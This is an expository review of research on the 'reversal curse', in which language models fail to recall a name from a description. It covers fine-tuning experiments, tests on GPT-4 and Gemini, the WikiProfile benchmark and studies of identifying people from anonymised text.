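In that experiment, the researchers chose the relevant document themselves. A real system would have to find the document about Barrington from a description of her, which ordinary text search can often do.

### A controlled comparison with Gemini

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with giving the same dataset as a prompt to the model without fine-tuning. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with longer prompts, and because many documents repeated the same facts.

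The model got a question right if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than each of several alternatives. It did not see the options. This is more lenient than exact match, since the correct name only has to be more probable than a few others.

Three of their datasets test reversal. The first is the celebrity data from Berglund and colleagues. The second has 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each of which appears in ten training examples. The test question is whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. A model that only swapped the two words would wrongly choose "more". Jeon and colleagues call this error over-reversal.

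The third dataset describes a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. The hierarchy comes from the real world, but nonsense words replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, "dogs are a type of mammals" becomes "gruds are a type of abmes", and the reversed version is "abmes include gruds". The training text consists of 2,200 short articles written somewhat in the style of Wikipedia.

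| Dataset | Fine-tuning alone | Dataset in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | Near zero | Nearly perfect | About as high as in the prompt |
| Nonsense comparisons | Lowest of the three | Better, by a smaller margin | Best |
| Nonsense hierarchy (reversals) | Above chance | Substantially better | Substantially better |

The celebrity result resolves the doubt about the GPT-3 prompts, since here the model had to pick out the right person from the whole dataset. It also explains why the fine-tuned model scored near zero on questions with one right name and three wrong ones, where guessing would give 25%. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always gave the highest probability to names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question was.

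The training data had two sets of celebrities, one with the name always before the description and one with both orders. The test covers only the first set. If the wrong options came equally from both sets, about 89% of questions would offer at least one name from the second set (with 30 people in each), and the model would choose it. This tendency probably also explains why GPT-3 scored 0.0% rather than the 3.3% expected from random guessing among 30 names. It had learned to answer descriptions with names from the second set.

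The advantage of putting the facts in the prompt varies. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy with the dataset in the prompt fell considerably. They suggest that models use a long prompt less well when it is full of unfamiliar words, which would explain the smaller gap on the nonsense comparisons. On some tests, such as drawing a conclusion from two statements, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the facts in the prompt than with plain fine-tuning. The study covers only the Gemini 1.5 Flash models, but Lampinen and colleagues expect the findings to extend to others because researchers have seen both the weakness of fine-tuning and the strength of prompting in several model families.

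### When fine-tuning did produce reversals

Fine-tuning alone scored above chance on reversals in the nonsense hierarchy, which seems to contradict the reversal curse. Lampinen and colleagues think the other facts in the data help. Suppose a model has trained on "birds include eagles" and is tested on what eagles are a type of. If the training text also says that eagles have wings and that birds have wings, the model can get from eagles to birds by association, without reversing the original sentence.

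In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues tested this explanation with a larger version of the hierarchy and models trained from scratch. In one version of the test, such associations point to the right answer. In the other, the questions and the wrong answers come from the same branch of the hierarchy, so all the options have similar attributes. The model did fairly well on reversals in the first version, but its accuracy dropped in the second, which supports the view that it was inferring the answer from related facts.

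Experiments on isolated facts, such as those about the invented celebrities, therefore show the failure more clearly than experiments on connected facts, but they probably overstate how often a model would fail on real subjects that many documents describe in different ways.

### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

If a model can reverse facts in its prompt, it can write out the reversals to be added to the fine-tuning data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues did this with two prompts. A "local" prompt gave a language model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and anything that follows from it. The examples in this prompt included a reversal, from "trillips are taller than zax" to "zax are shorter than trillips". A "global" prompt gave the model the whole training set and one document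 from it, and asked it to work out all the consequences of that document. The researchers then fine-tuned on the original data and the new text.

On the celebrity data, adding inferences to the fine-tuning set raised accuracy on the reversed questions from near zero to about the level the model reached with the facts in its prompt. In the nonsense hierarchy, it often did better than putting the facts in the prompt. Every type of added inference helped, and those from the global prompt generally helped most.

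The training data now contains sentences such as "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington", so a question that gives the description follows an order that the model has trained on. The model does the reversing before fine-tuning, with the fact in its prompt, and fine-tuning only stores the result. Reverse training instead feeds the text to the model backwards, but both methods put the description before the name.

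Lampinen and colleagues also found that it helped to split the expanded documents into single sentences and train on each one separately. They argue that this is because a model learns little from a sentence when the text before it makes it easy to predict. If a document states a fact and then its reversal, the model can copy the name from a few words earlier, as it can in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies that repeat the full name in every sentence. Splitting the documents removes the earlier mention, so the model has to learn the link.

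The method takes computing time, and someone has to anticipate which kinds of inference will be useful. *Latent learning* makes this point in favor of retrieval, which puts the original document back into the prompt, so no one has to choose the inferences before a question arrives.

### Objections to the fine-tuning experiments

Andrew Mayne's undated post *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication* argues that the reversal curse is a product of the training format. He says Berglund and colleagues trained models on chats in which the user asks "Who wrote Sharks in Space?" and the assistant replies with the author's name. He argues that chat models learn mainly from the assistant's replies, so a model trained this way doesn't learn the whole fact. He invented some books and authors, trained a model in this format, and then trained it again with all the relevant information in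 the assistant's reply. He reports that the second version could answer in both directions.

His description does not match Experiment 1. Its documents are plain sentences, and its GPT-3 models are base models, which have no assistant role. Berglund and colleagues also state that they "do not mask loss on prompts", so the models trained on every word of each document. They therefore learned to predict the name too, but it came before the description.

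Mayne describes his positive result in words rather than accuracy figures, and it could have happened without any reversal. If the assistant's reply was a full sentence, such as "John Whistleheim wrote Sharks in Space", the title comes before the author in the question and after the author in the reply. The training text would then contain both orders, and either test question would follow one of them. This explanation fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that, across four reversal benchmarks, models succeed only when training explicitly makes them predict the entity that the reverse question asks for.

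Other groups have reproduced the original result. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including Llama-2 7B, on invented name-first facts, and standard fine-tuning always gave 0% in reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* also reports 0% for GLM models fine-tuned with next-token prediction, even though these models first learn by filling in blanks using the text on both sides.

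A second objection is that fine-tuning on a few thousand artificial sentences may not resemble the way a model learns facts in its original training. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They chose fine-tuning because of the cost, and they cite a study by Roger Grosse and colleagues of influential training examples in models of up to 52 billion parameters. In that study, examples with the same order as the test prompt had far more influence than reversed ones. The study relies on approximations and private models, but it concerns ordinary training text. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch, although on artificial biographies.

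Kitouni and colleagues found the same failure on WikiReversal, a task they created to be more realistic than the artificial sentences and to resemble fine-tuning on a specialized body of knowledge. The failure also occurs with model editing, a technique that changes a model's weights directly to replace a fact. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found that most editing methods did not make the right answer to the reversed question any more probable. Supplying the new fact in the prompt helped to some extent.

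None of these replies shows that the failure matters much to someone using a chatbot. One of the authors wrote under the forum post that it is probably "not a big deal in practice", because training text presents many facts in both directions. The fact that nobody had noticed the failure before also suggests this. The facts at risk appear rarely and in only one order, such as the names of celebrities' parents, which Berglund and colleagues used to test GPT-4.

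## Asking released models about real people and texts

Experiments with invented facts do not show how often released models fail at inverse search when people ask them about the real world. In 2023, Berglund et al. and Allen-Zhu and Li each studied this by questioning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could measure how much worse the models did in reverse, but they could not establish why without access to the training text.

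### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb, a film database. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, and it succeeded for 33% of the pairs. In their best-known example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

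The 33% comes from a generous scoring rule. The prompt asked GPT-4 to name "a child" of the parent, and many parents have several children, so a true answer might not be the celebrity on the list. The researchers therefore asked each question ten times, with a setting that lets the answers vary, and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. They also report a stricter figure of 28%, which is apparently the share of all answers that named the celebrity, because they scored GPT-3.5 that way in the same chart.

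If so, the small difference between the two figures suggests that GPT-4 failed on the same pairs every time. If it had a 28% chance of success on every try, it would have succeeded at least once in ten tries on about 96% of the pairs. Instead, it named the celebrity on roughly 85% of tries for a third of the pairs, and never for the rest.

Some details of the setup may have lowered the reverse score. Berglund and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to answer "I don't know" when it had no answer, and one of the three worked examples gave that response, which discouraged guessing. They note that slightly different prompts could produce higher accuracy. The parents' names also came from GPT-4, and the researchers do not describe checking them against another source. If GPT-4 got a parent wrong, the reverse question about that parent had no right answer.

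GPT-4 may instead have known the answer but declined to give it. OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private people, and a celebrity's mother is often one. In The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*, GPT-4 refused the reporter's request to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, citing the privacy of people who are not public figures.

To test this explanation, Berglund and colleagues put the questions to base models from the Llama-1 family, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. They measured the probability each model assigned to the correct name, so a refusal could not hide the answer. All the models were much better at naming the parent than the child. Refusals therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although they may have lowered GPT-4's score.

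The Decoder also reports that the researchers found 519 facts that the model could reproduce in only one direction. But 519 is 33% of 1,573, so it may instead be the number of pairs that GPT-4 could reverse, which would mean that it failed on about 1,050.

### Earlier sentences, missing characters and birth dates

Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between June and September 2023 on four tasks, each with a forward and a reverse version.

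| Material | Size | Forward question | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen's six novels | 1,446 to 3,234 pairs of sentences per novel | Which sentence comes next? | Which sentence comes before? |
| Wikipedia biographies (the WikiBio dataset) | 4,779 people | When was this person born? | Who was born on this date in this city and had this occupation? |
| Chinese idioms of four characters | 2,244 idioms | Fill in a later character | Fill in the first character |
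| Chinese poems | 233 pairs of lines | Give the second line | Give the first line |

Only the biographies test inverse search. The other three tasks test more broadly whether a model can produce earlier text when given later text. Allen-Zhu and Li report that both models had great difficulty in the reverse direction.

On 2,873 pairs of sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 gave the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time and the previous sentence 0.8% of the time.

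This test is closer to the controlled experiments than the others are. Almost every copy of the novel has its sentences in the same order, so the model is unlikely to have trained on them in reverse. The answers in both directions are also similar, since they are sentences of 50 to 300 characters from the same book. One remaining difference is that GPT-4 would write the next sentence anyway if it just continued the text.

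For the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li started with 582,659 people and kept the 33,617 with a complete birth date, birthplace, occupation and death date. They asked GPT-3.5 once for each person's birth date and kept the 4,779 people it got right. GPT-4 gave the correct birth date for 99% of this group. The reverse question gave the birth date, city and occupation and asked for the name, with half a point for getting only the first or last name right.

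The idioms and poems address the objection that people also find inverse search hard. A person who knows a common idiom can usually supply any one missing character, including the first. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would get the first character right more than 80% of the time. They do not report testing anyone, so the comparison with humans is plausible but unmeasured. Researchers later gave a similar poem test to diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right.

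Bible verses were the one exception. When Allen-Zhu and Li asked for the verse before a given one, the model could often find it by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in web text, so the model has probably trained on each step in the order it needs. Nothing similar connects a sentence in a novel to the one before it.

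### Choosing facts that the model already knows

Both groups asked for people's names only when a model had answered the forward question correctly. This leaves out facts the model never learned, but it also makes the gap between the two directions look larger than it is.

Suppose that researchers ask a model about 1,000 facts in both directions. It gets 500 right in each direction, but not the same 500.

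| | Right in reverse | Wrong in reverse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right forward | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Wrong forward | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The model scores 50% in both directions. If the researchers keep only the 500 facts that the model got right in the forward direction, its forward score is 100% by construction, and its reverse score is 300 out of 500, or 60%. A 40-point gap appears, even though the model is no worse in reverse, because the researchers have thrown out the 200 facts that it could answer only in reverse.

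The same effect complicates the comparison of 79% with 33% for GPT-4. The 79% covers all the questions about parents, while the 33% covers only the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the forward direction, so its forward score on those pairs is 100%.

Still, the choice of facts cannot explain the whole gap. If there were 2,000 questions about parents, GPT-4 failed 427 of them, and nobody asked it the reverse versions of those. If it had failed all of the reverse versions too, its reverse score over the full set would be 26%. If it had answered them all correctly, which is very unlikely, the score would be 47%, still more than 30 points below its 79% on the questions about parents.

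The tests of GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models avoid the worst of the problem, since the researchers chose the pairs based on GPT-4's answers rather than the tested model's. Those models also did much better in the forward direction than in reverse. The biographies are harder to interpret because GPT-3.5's answers determined which people stayed in the test. Only 14% did, so the reverse score on the other 86% could be almost anything.

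Researchers could check for this effect by also taking the facts that a model gets right in reverse and measuring how many it gets right forward. In the example above, the result would again be 60%, showing that the two directions are equally strong. If a model really has most of its facts in the forward direction only, the result should instead be close to 100%. Neither group reports this comparison.

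The Austen test does not have this problem, because Allen-Zhu and Li included every pair of sentences of suitable length whether or not the model could recite them. However, they also tested Shakespeare's sonnets and some less common Chinese poems, and left these out of the main results because the models did poorly in the forward direction too. The four published tasks are therefore ones where a large gap was possible.

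### Other explanations for the gap

**The order of facts in the training text.** Berglund and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training text rarely put the parent before the celebrity. According to The Decoder, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said that text probably describes Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother much more often than it describes him as her son. If this is the cause, the gap is an example of the reversal curse.

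But people outside OpenAI cannot count the training sentences, so they also cannot tell why GPT-4 got a third of the pairs right. It may have trained on those facts in both orders, or training on the forward order may have helped a little in reverse, which would conflict with the fine-tuning results. The score would be the same either way.

Berglund and colleagues suggest a way to settle this with the older models GPT-J and BLOOM. Other researchers have already marked where each entity appears in these models' training data. Anyone repeating the test could use this information to find real facts that appear in only one order, and then ask the models about those.

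A model could be worse at naming an obscure person's son than a famous person's mother, even if its training text stated the parent-child relationship equally often in both orders. Tom Cruise's name appears in a huge number of documents and nearly always refers to the same man. His mother's name appears in far fewer, and other women may share it.

Models can also guess the answers to some reverse questions. A model asked to name a child of Karen Lawrence could guess Jennifer Lawrence from the surname, and the prompt for the Llama-1 models used this pair as a worked example. Correct guesses like this raise the reverse score without any inverse search. Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, have different surnames, so their case is a harder test.

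People also have some difficulty with reversed order. Berglund and colleagues point out that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and psychologists have found similar effects in memory experiments. However, Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in humans as stark as the complete failure of their fine-tuned models.

**Contamination.** Publishing an example of a failure can make it useless for later tests. Since September 2023, articles and forum posts have repeated the question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son with its answer. A model trained on them has seen the mother's name before her son's and can answer by forward retrieval. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, tells students that newer models will probably identify her correctly and gives the study's release date as a hint to why. The researchers also put their data on GitHub, so the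 other pairs may have entered training text.

The results above are for models from 2023. Allen-Zhu and Li added a few examples from May 2024 in which GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed, but no new scores. No one appears to have published a repeat of either group's tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is the WikiProfile benchmark by Calderon and colleagues, which tests recent models on direct and reverse questions about facts from Wikipedia.

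A repeat of the celebrity test would need people who are not on the published list. Publication should have affected the Austen test less, since people discussing it have little reason to quote the novel's sentences in reverse order. But a current model that reasons at length before answering could recite the chapter until it reaches the sentence, which would turn the task into forward retrieval.

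### Naming people from texts with the names removed

Privacy researchers have run related tests in which they remove a person's name from a text and ask a model who the person is. As in inverse search, the model must get from a description to a name. But the tests have no forward version, so they cannot show a gap between the two directions. A long text also usually offers far more clues than a birth date.

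Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk*, tested whether models could name 10,000 people from their Wikipedia pages. They paraphrased each page, masked the name and gave the model the first 1,000 characters. The model had five guesses. A guess counted if any part of the name was right, so "Max Orwell" would count for George Orwell. GPT-4 scored 71% and GPT-3.5 scored 52%.

This is a lenient standard, because correctly guessing a common first name is enough to score. Nyffenegger and colleagues also report a weighted score in which a match on the last name makes up 65% of the total. Together, the two scores imply that GPT-4 got the last name right for about 62% of people and GPT-3.5 for about 43%.

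These results are far above the near-zero scores on invented biographies but do not contradict them. The researchers included only people with long Wikipedia pages, a rough measure of prominence, and other documents probably describe many of these people before naming them.

Scores also rose with model size and with text length, mostly up to about 2,000 characters. Models with instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) did much better than versions of the same models without it, although both had trained on the same original text. Some of the failures therefore came from misunderstanding the task, so a low score can understate what a model knows.

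The same researchers then tried 7,673 rulings by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which removes people's names before publication. The court checked the plausible guesses, and only one person had been named correctly, by two small models trained on legal text. The researchers gave GPT-4 the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most reasonable guesses, and it consistently replied that the person was not in the text. It is unclear whether GPT-4 was unable to name the people or was declining to. For most of these rulings, nobody outside the court knows whether the public record contains enough to identify the person.

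Nyffenegger and colleagues matched seven rulings to newspaper articles by hand to confirm that the people were identifiable. No model could name any of the seven from its weights. When the researchers used a search system to add relevant articles to the prompt, GPT-4 identified five and GPT-3.5 identified four, though in most cases only by part of the name. The sample is tiny, but the result matches the difference between in-weights and in-context facts in the fine-tuning experiments.

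More recent tests of this kind often allow web search, so they are unsuitable for measuring what is in a model's weights. For example, the agents in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) identify people by searching the web and comparing sources. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is more useful here because it tests some models with and without search.

The researchers built 822 fictional interviews around real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. A model wrote each interview from facts on web pages that the person had linked to. The researchers then removed all people's names, and details such as the title of a book the speaker had written. Since the interviews are new, no model could have memorised them.

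Without search, three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) identified 15% to 28% of the people. The best systems, all with search, identified 47% to 48%. So current models can sometimes name real people from paraphrased facts alone, including people less prominent than those with long Wikipedia pages. The test does not show whether those facts came before or after the person's name in the models' training data.

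Wen and Li also show how much refusals can distort such a test. In one comparison, adding privacy instructions to the prompt lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. In 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it through search. A model's failure to give a name is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't know the name, which is why base models like Llama-1 were a useful check in the celebrity test.

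The highest scores come from a task that is less like inverse search. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no search and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from the machine-learning conference ICML 2020, which never made those reviews public. It could use the writing style and opinions in the text as well as any facts about the author, so the result does not measure how well it names people from their attributes.

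Desai and colleagues also found that a model's self-reported familiarity with an author predicts whether it can name that author from a text. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a person's name and asked how familiar it was with that person. It then named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it had rated as well known, and of fewer than 2% of texts by people it had rated as completely unknown. A model that has a lot of information associated with a name is thus more likely to find that name from a text. But people who publish a lot also appear in more kinds of documents, including ones that mention their work before their name, so the controlled experiments would predict this pattern even if the model could not reverse a single fact.

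## Recognising, recalling and reasoning towards the name

A model that cannot name Anya from her birth date may have no link from the date to her name in its weights, or it may have the link but fail to activate it. A missing link calls for new training text that puts the date first, while a link that is hard to reach might only need a better prompt or time to reason. A wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have compared recall with recognition, and immediate answers with answers that follow some reasoning.

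### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues at Google Research built the WikiProfile benchmark in 2026 for this kind of comparison. It contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions and used Google Search to discard those with more than one right answer. The researchers then reviewed the 237 most doubtful facts by hand and removed 43.

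One of the facts comes from the page on Love and Money, a Scottish band. According to the page, three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The ten questions are:

- Two storage questions, which give the model the page's text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. The model has to continue the text or answer a question about it.
- Two direct questions, which ask for the bassist.
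- Two reverse questions, such as "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?"
- Multiple-choice versions of the two direct and two reverse questions.

The researchers asked each model every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its clearly correct or incorrect answers are correct. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage questions, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions without options.

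These rules are stricter about recall than about storage, so some gap between the two would appear even in a model with no particular recall problem. Calderon and colleagues also found the same overall pattern with pass marks as high as 0.99, but raising the pass mark does not remove the difference between "at least one" and "all four".

The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Developers had trained the Gemini and GPT-5 models to think, and the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 and the open-weight Gemma 3 models to do so. They did not allow thinking on the storage questions, because it could let a model work out a fact it had not stored.

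| Model | Encodes | Knows without thinking | Knows with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.2% | 73.2% | 86.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97.5% | 66.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.1% | 45.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8% | 43.8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
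| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8% | 41.5% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The strongest models encode nearly all the facts in the benchmark, but without thinking they fail to reliably recall a quarter to a third of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that most of these models' errors come from failed recall rather than from facts they never learned.

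Rare facts show the same pattern. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It can recall 63.3% of the rare facts it encodes and 84.6% of the popular ones.

### Direct and reverse questions

Without thinking, GPT-5 passes the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and the reverse questions for 74%. All the other models except Gemini-2.5-Flash also do worse on reverse questions.

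The nine-point gap is tiny compared with the results on invented people, where inverse search fails almost completely. This is probably because the Wikipedia page determines which question counts as reverse, but the models also trained on other documents. An article about Bobby Paterson's career would name him before the band, so a model trained on that article has already seen the order used in the "reverse" question. The 74% therefore measures performance on facts that training text probably states in a mixture of orders.

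The published figures also allow a check that was not possible for the celebrity-parent test. GPT-5 encodes and knows 61.6% of all the facts, or about 65% of the 95.3% it encodes. Combining this with the direct and reverse scores gives a rough breakdown of every 100 encoded facts:

| | Passes reverse | Fails reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Passes direct | 65 | 18 |
| Fails direct | 9 | 8 |

GPT-5 can reverse about 78% of the facts it answers directly (65 of 83), and it can directly answer about 87% of the facts it gets right in reverse (65 of 74). If it had learned nearly everything in the forward direction only, the second figure would be close to 100%. The asymmetry is moderate, and smaller than it appears from the first figure alone.

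In multiple choice, reverse questions are no longer harder than direct ones. They are easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers shuffled the options so that each position held the right answer exactly twice in eight tries, which means a model that always chose the same position would fail.

Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the association in both directions and only struggle to produce the answer. Their definitions do not establish this, because they count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in the order of the Wikipedia page. Any failure on the reverse question then counts as a recall failure, even if the weights contain no reverse link. The main evidence for a stored reverse link is therefore the multiple-choice results.

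### Choosing a name after fine-tuning

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, compared recall with recognition on facts where they controlled whether the name or the description came first. They fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on the celebrities from Berglund and colleagues, leaving out the people described in both orders.

The table gives the range of scores across the six models. The recall scores measure how many of the expected words appear in the answer, a more lenient measure than exact match. On the multiple-choice questions, random guessing would score 25%.

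| Task | People described name first | People described description first |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the name, given the description | 0.3–3.9% | 84.6–94.2% |
| Pick the name from four options | 64.8–78.3% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Produce the description, given the name | 91.5–97.4% | 4.9–11.1% |
| Pick the description from four options | 65.3–74.7% | 24.2–28.2% |

After training on sentences about Daphne Barrington that put her name first, the models almost never produce it when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", but they usually pick her name from four options.

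The second column is more surprising. Models trained on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" easily name Hawthorne when asked who the composer is, but do little better than guessing when asked the same question with four names to choose from.

Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters gave similar results, picking the right name about 66% of the time for people whose name came before their description and about 27% of the time for the others. Lin and colleagues also repeated the experiment with invented novels, with titles in place of names and plots in place of descriptions. The models could again apply only the facts in which the title came first.

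Lin and colleagues suggest that models answer these questions by starting from the names. To test this, they asked four of the fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. When the question gave a description and four names, 70% to 97% of the facts the models wrote began with a name. The original chat models, tested on 149 real celebrities, began with a name more than 90% of the time. In a separate analysis of attention and gradients, the names in the prompt influenced the answer more than the descriptions did in the middle and later layers.

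This habit may come from ordinary text. In a sample of English Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, the name was the subject of 76.9%. Lin and colleagues could not test this explanation properly because they lacked access to the models' pretraining data.

Lin and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data instead of three, but the models still guessed about the description-first people. Adding multiple-choice practice about other invented people helped with the people in the practice questions but not with the rest.

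### Whether recognition proves that the reverse link exists

A model can recognise the right name without any stored link from the description to the name. Suppose it must choose which of four bands Bobby Paterson helped to form. It can recall each band's bassist and choose the band with Paterson. To identify the correct answer, Love and Money, it needs only the link from the band to Paterson, which follows the order on the Wikipedia page.

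Each band's name has its own position in the prompt, so the network can retrieve what it has stored about all four in parallel and then compare the results with the question, without writing any of this down.

The results from Lin and colleagues favor this forward-lookup explanation over a stored reverse link. Only the models that could produce a description from a name could pick the right name from four options. Those that could produce a name from a description had the link that the question seems to need, and should have done best if recognition used it, but they could only guess.

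Lin and colleagues also tried masked training on two Llama 2 models, which raised recall of the name for the name-first people from under 3% to about 90%. But the models picked the right name from four options 52% to 55% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% after ordinary fine-tuning. Recognition clearly did not rise with reverse recall, though the two training setups differ in other ways.

Results from the Gemini model that Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned on the same celebrities suggest the same thing. Its prompt did not include the options, so it had no candidates to look up, and it scored near zero. The comparison with Lin and colleagues' result is imperfect, because Gemini's wrong options may have included names that it gave regardless of the description, while Lin and colleagues took all four options from the same group of people.

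Lin and colleagues consider another explanation, that the models choose the name that appeared most often with the description in training. They point out that this strategy would work equally well for both groups of people, whether the name or the description came first in the sentence.

This evidence comes from models fine-tuned on isolated facts, so it does not settle how GPT-5 recognises the names of real bands. A weak reverse link is quite plausible for some real facts. If a few documents mention Paterson before the band, training on them could make "Love and Money" somewhat more probable after his name, but not the most probable band. The model would then fail to recall the name but still choose it over three alternatives.

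WikiProfile's options can also partly give the answer away. One wrong option for the Love and Money question is Friends Again, which the question names as the band whose former members joined Paterson, so a careful reader can rule it out without knowing anything about Scottish music.

Further analysis of the same data could help separate the explanations. If models recognise names by forward lookup, they should do much worse on reverse multiple-choice questions about facts they cannot recall when asked directly. The comparison would have to account for how widely known each fact is, since popular facts are easier in every format.

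### Finding a name by generating and checking candidates

Forward lookup can also produce an answer when the question offers no options, as long as the model can supply the candidates itself. Calderon and colleagues give the example "Which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" A model could answer it in three steps:

1. List candidates. Text about a director often names her and then lists her films, so the model can retrieve the films in the forward direction.
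2. Retrieve the attribute of each candidate, in this case the festival where the film premiered.
3. Compare each result with the question and keep the film that matches. If several match, check another detail. If none does, extend the list or give up.

The researchers added Cortellesi's name to the question because many films could have premiered at the festival. Her name also leaves few candidates. Given only the festival, the model would need another way to find the right film, which may require the reverse link that it lacks.

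How well this works depends heavily on the number of candidates. Let L be the probability that the right entity is on the list and F the probability that the model retrieves its attribute correctly. Let e be the probability of accepting a wrong candidate by mistake, and k the number of wrong candidates that the model checks before it reaches the right one. If it stops at the first match, then

P(correct) = L × F × (1 − e)^k

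The table shows a worked example with assumed values. Each check takes 20 tokens, enough for a name, a birth date and a verdict. The model writes 100 tokens per second, wrongly accepts one candidate in 1,000, and finds the right one halfway down the list.

| Candidates | Tokens to check them all | Time | Chance of reaching the right one before a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
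| 40 | 800 | 8 seconds | 98% |
| 100,000 | 2 million | 5.6 hours | Practically zero |

With 40 candidates the procedure is quick and reliable. With the 100,000 people in the biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, errors are an even bigger problem than time. To have a 50% chance of getting halfway through the list without a false match, the model could wrongly accept at most about one candidate in 72,000. It would also have to check Anya's birth city, because birth dates are not unique, and it would first have to list all 100,000 names from memory.

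Writing out a check can also lower accuracy with only four candidates. When Lin and colleagues asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing a name for the name-first people, accuracy fell in all four models, in one case from 72% to 33%. The prompt asked for a single fact, so a model had to commit to one name before checking any of them.

In another case, a model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and then chose him. It had attached the question's description to the wrong name instead of retrieving what it had learned about Pendleton. A reliable check therefore needs to look up each candidate separately, ideally without repeating the expected answer.

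### What thinking changes

Thinking lets a model take steps like these. On WikiProfile, it raises GPT-5's score on direct questions by 12 points, to about 95% of encoded facts, and its score on reverse questions by 19 points, to about 93%. The gap between the two shrinks from nine points to two. Thinking also narrows the gap for most other models, but not for Gemini-2.5-Flash or the Gemma 3 models.

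It is not obvious why reasoning should help with a question like where Oasis played their first show, which takes only one fact to answer. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Thinking makes answers more varied, so at least one of the eight is more likely to be right.
- The model works out the answer from other facts.
- Thinking helps the model reach a fact that it has stored.

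They reject extra variety as the explanation for models trained to think, because these models also became more consistent, getting nearly all eight answers right on more facts, which variety alone could not cause. Variety does seem to be the main effect for Gemma 3 models that reasoned only because they were prompted to. These models gave at least one right answer more often, but were consistently right less often.

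Calderon and colleagues favor the third explanation, mainly because thinking helps more when the model has encoded the fact. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not know, and less than 20% of those it did not encode. They add that the questions need no complicated deduction.

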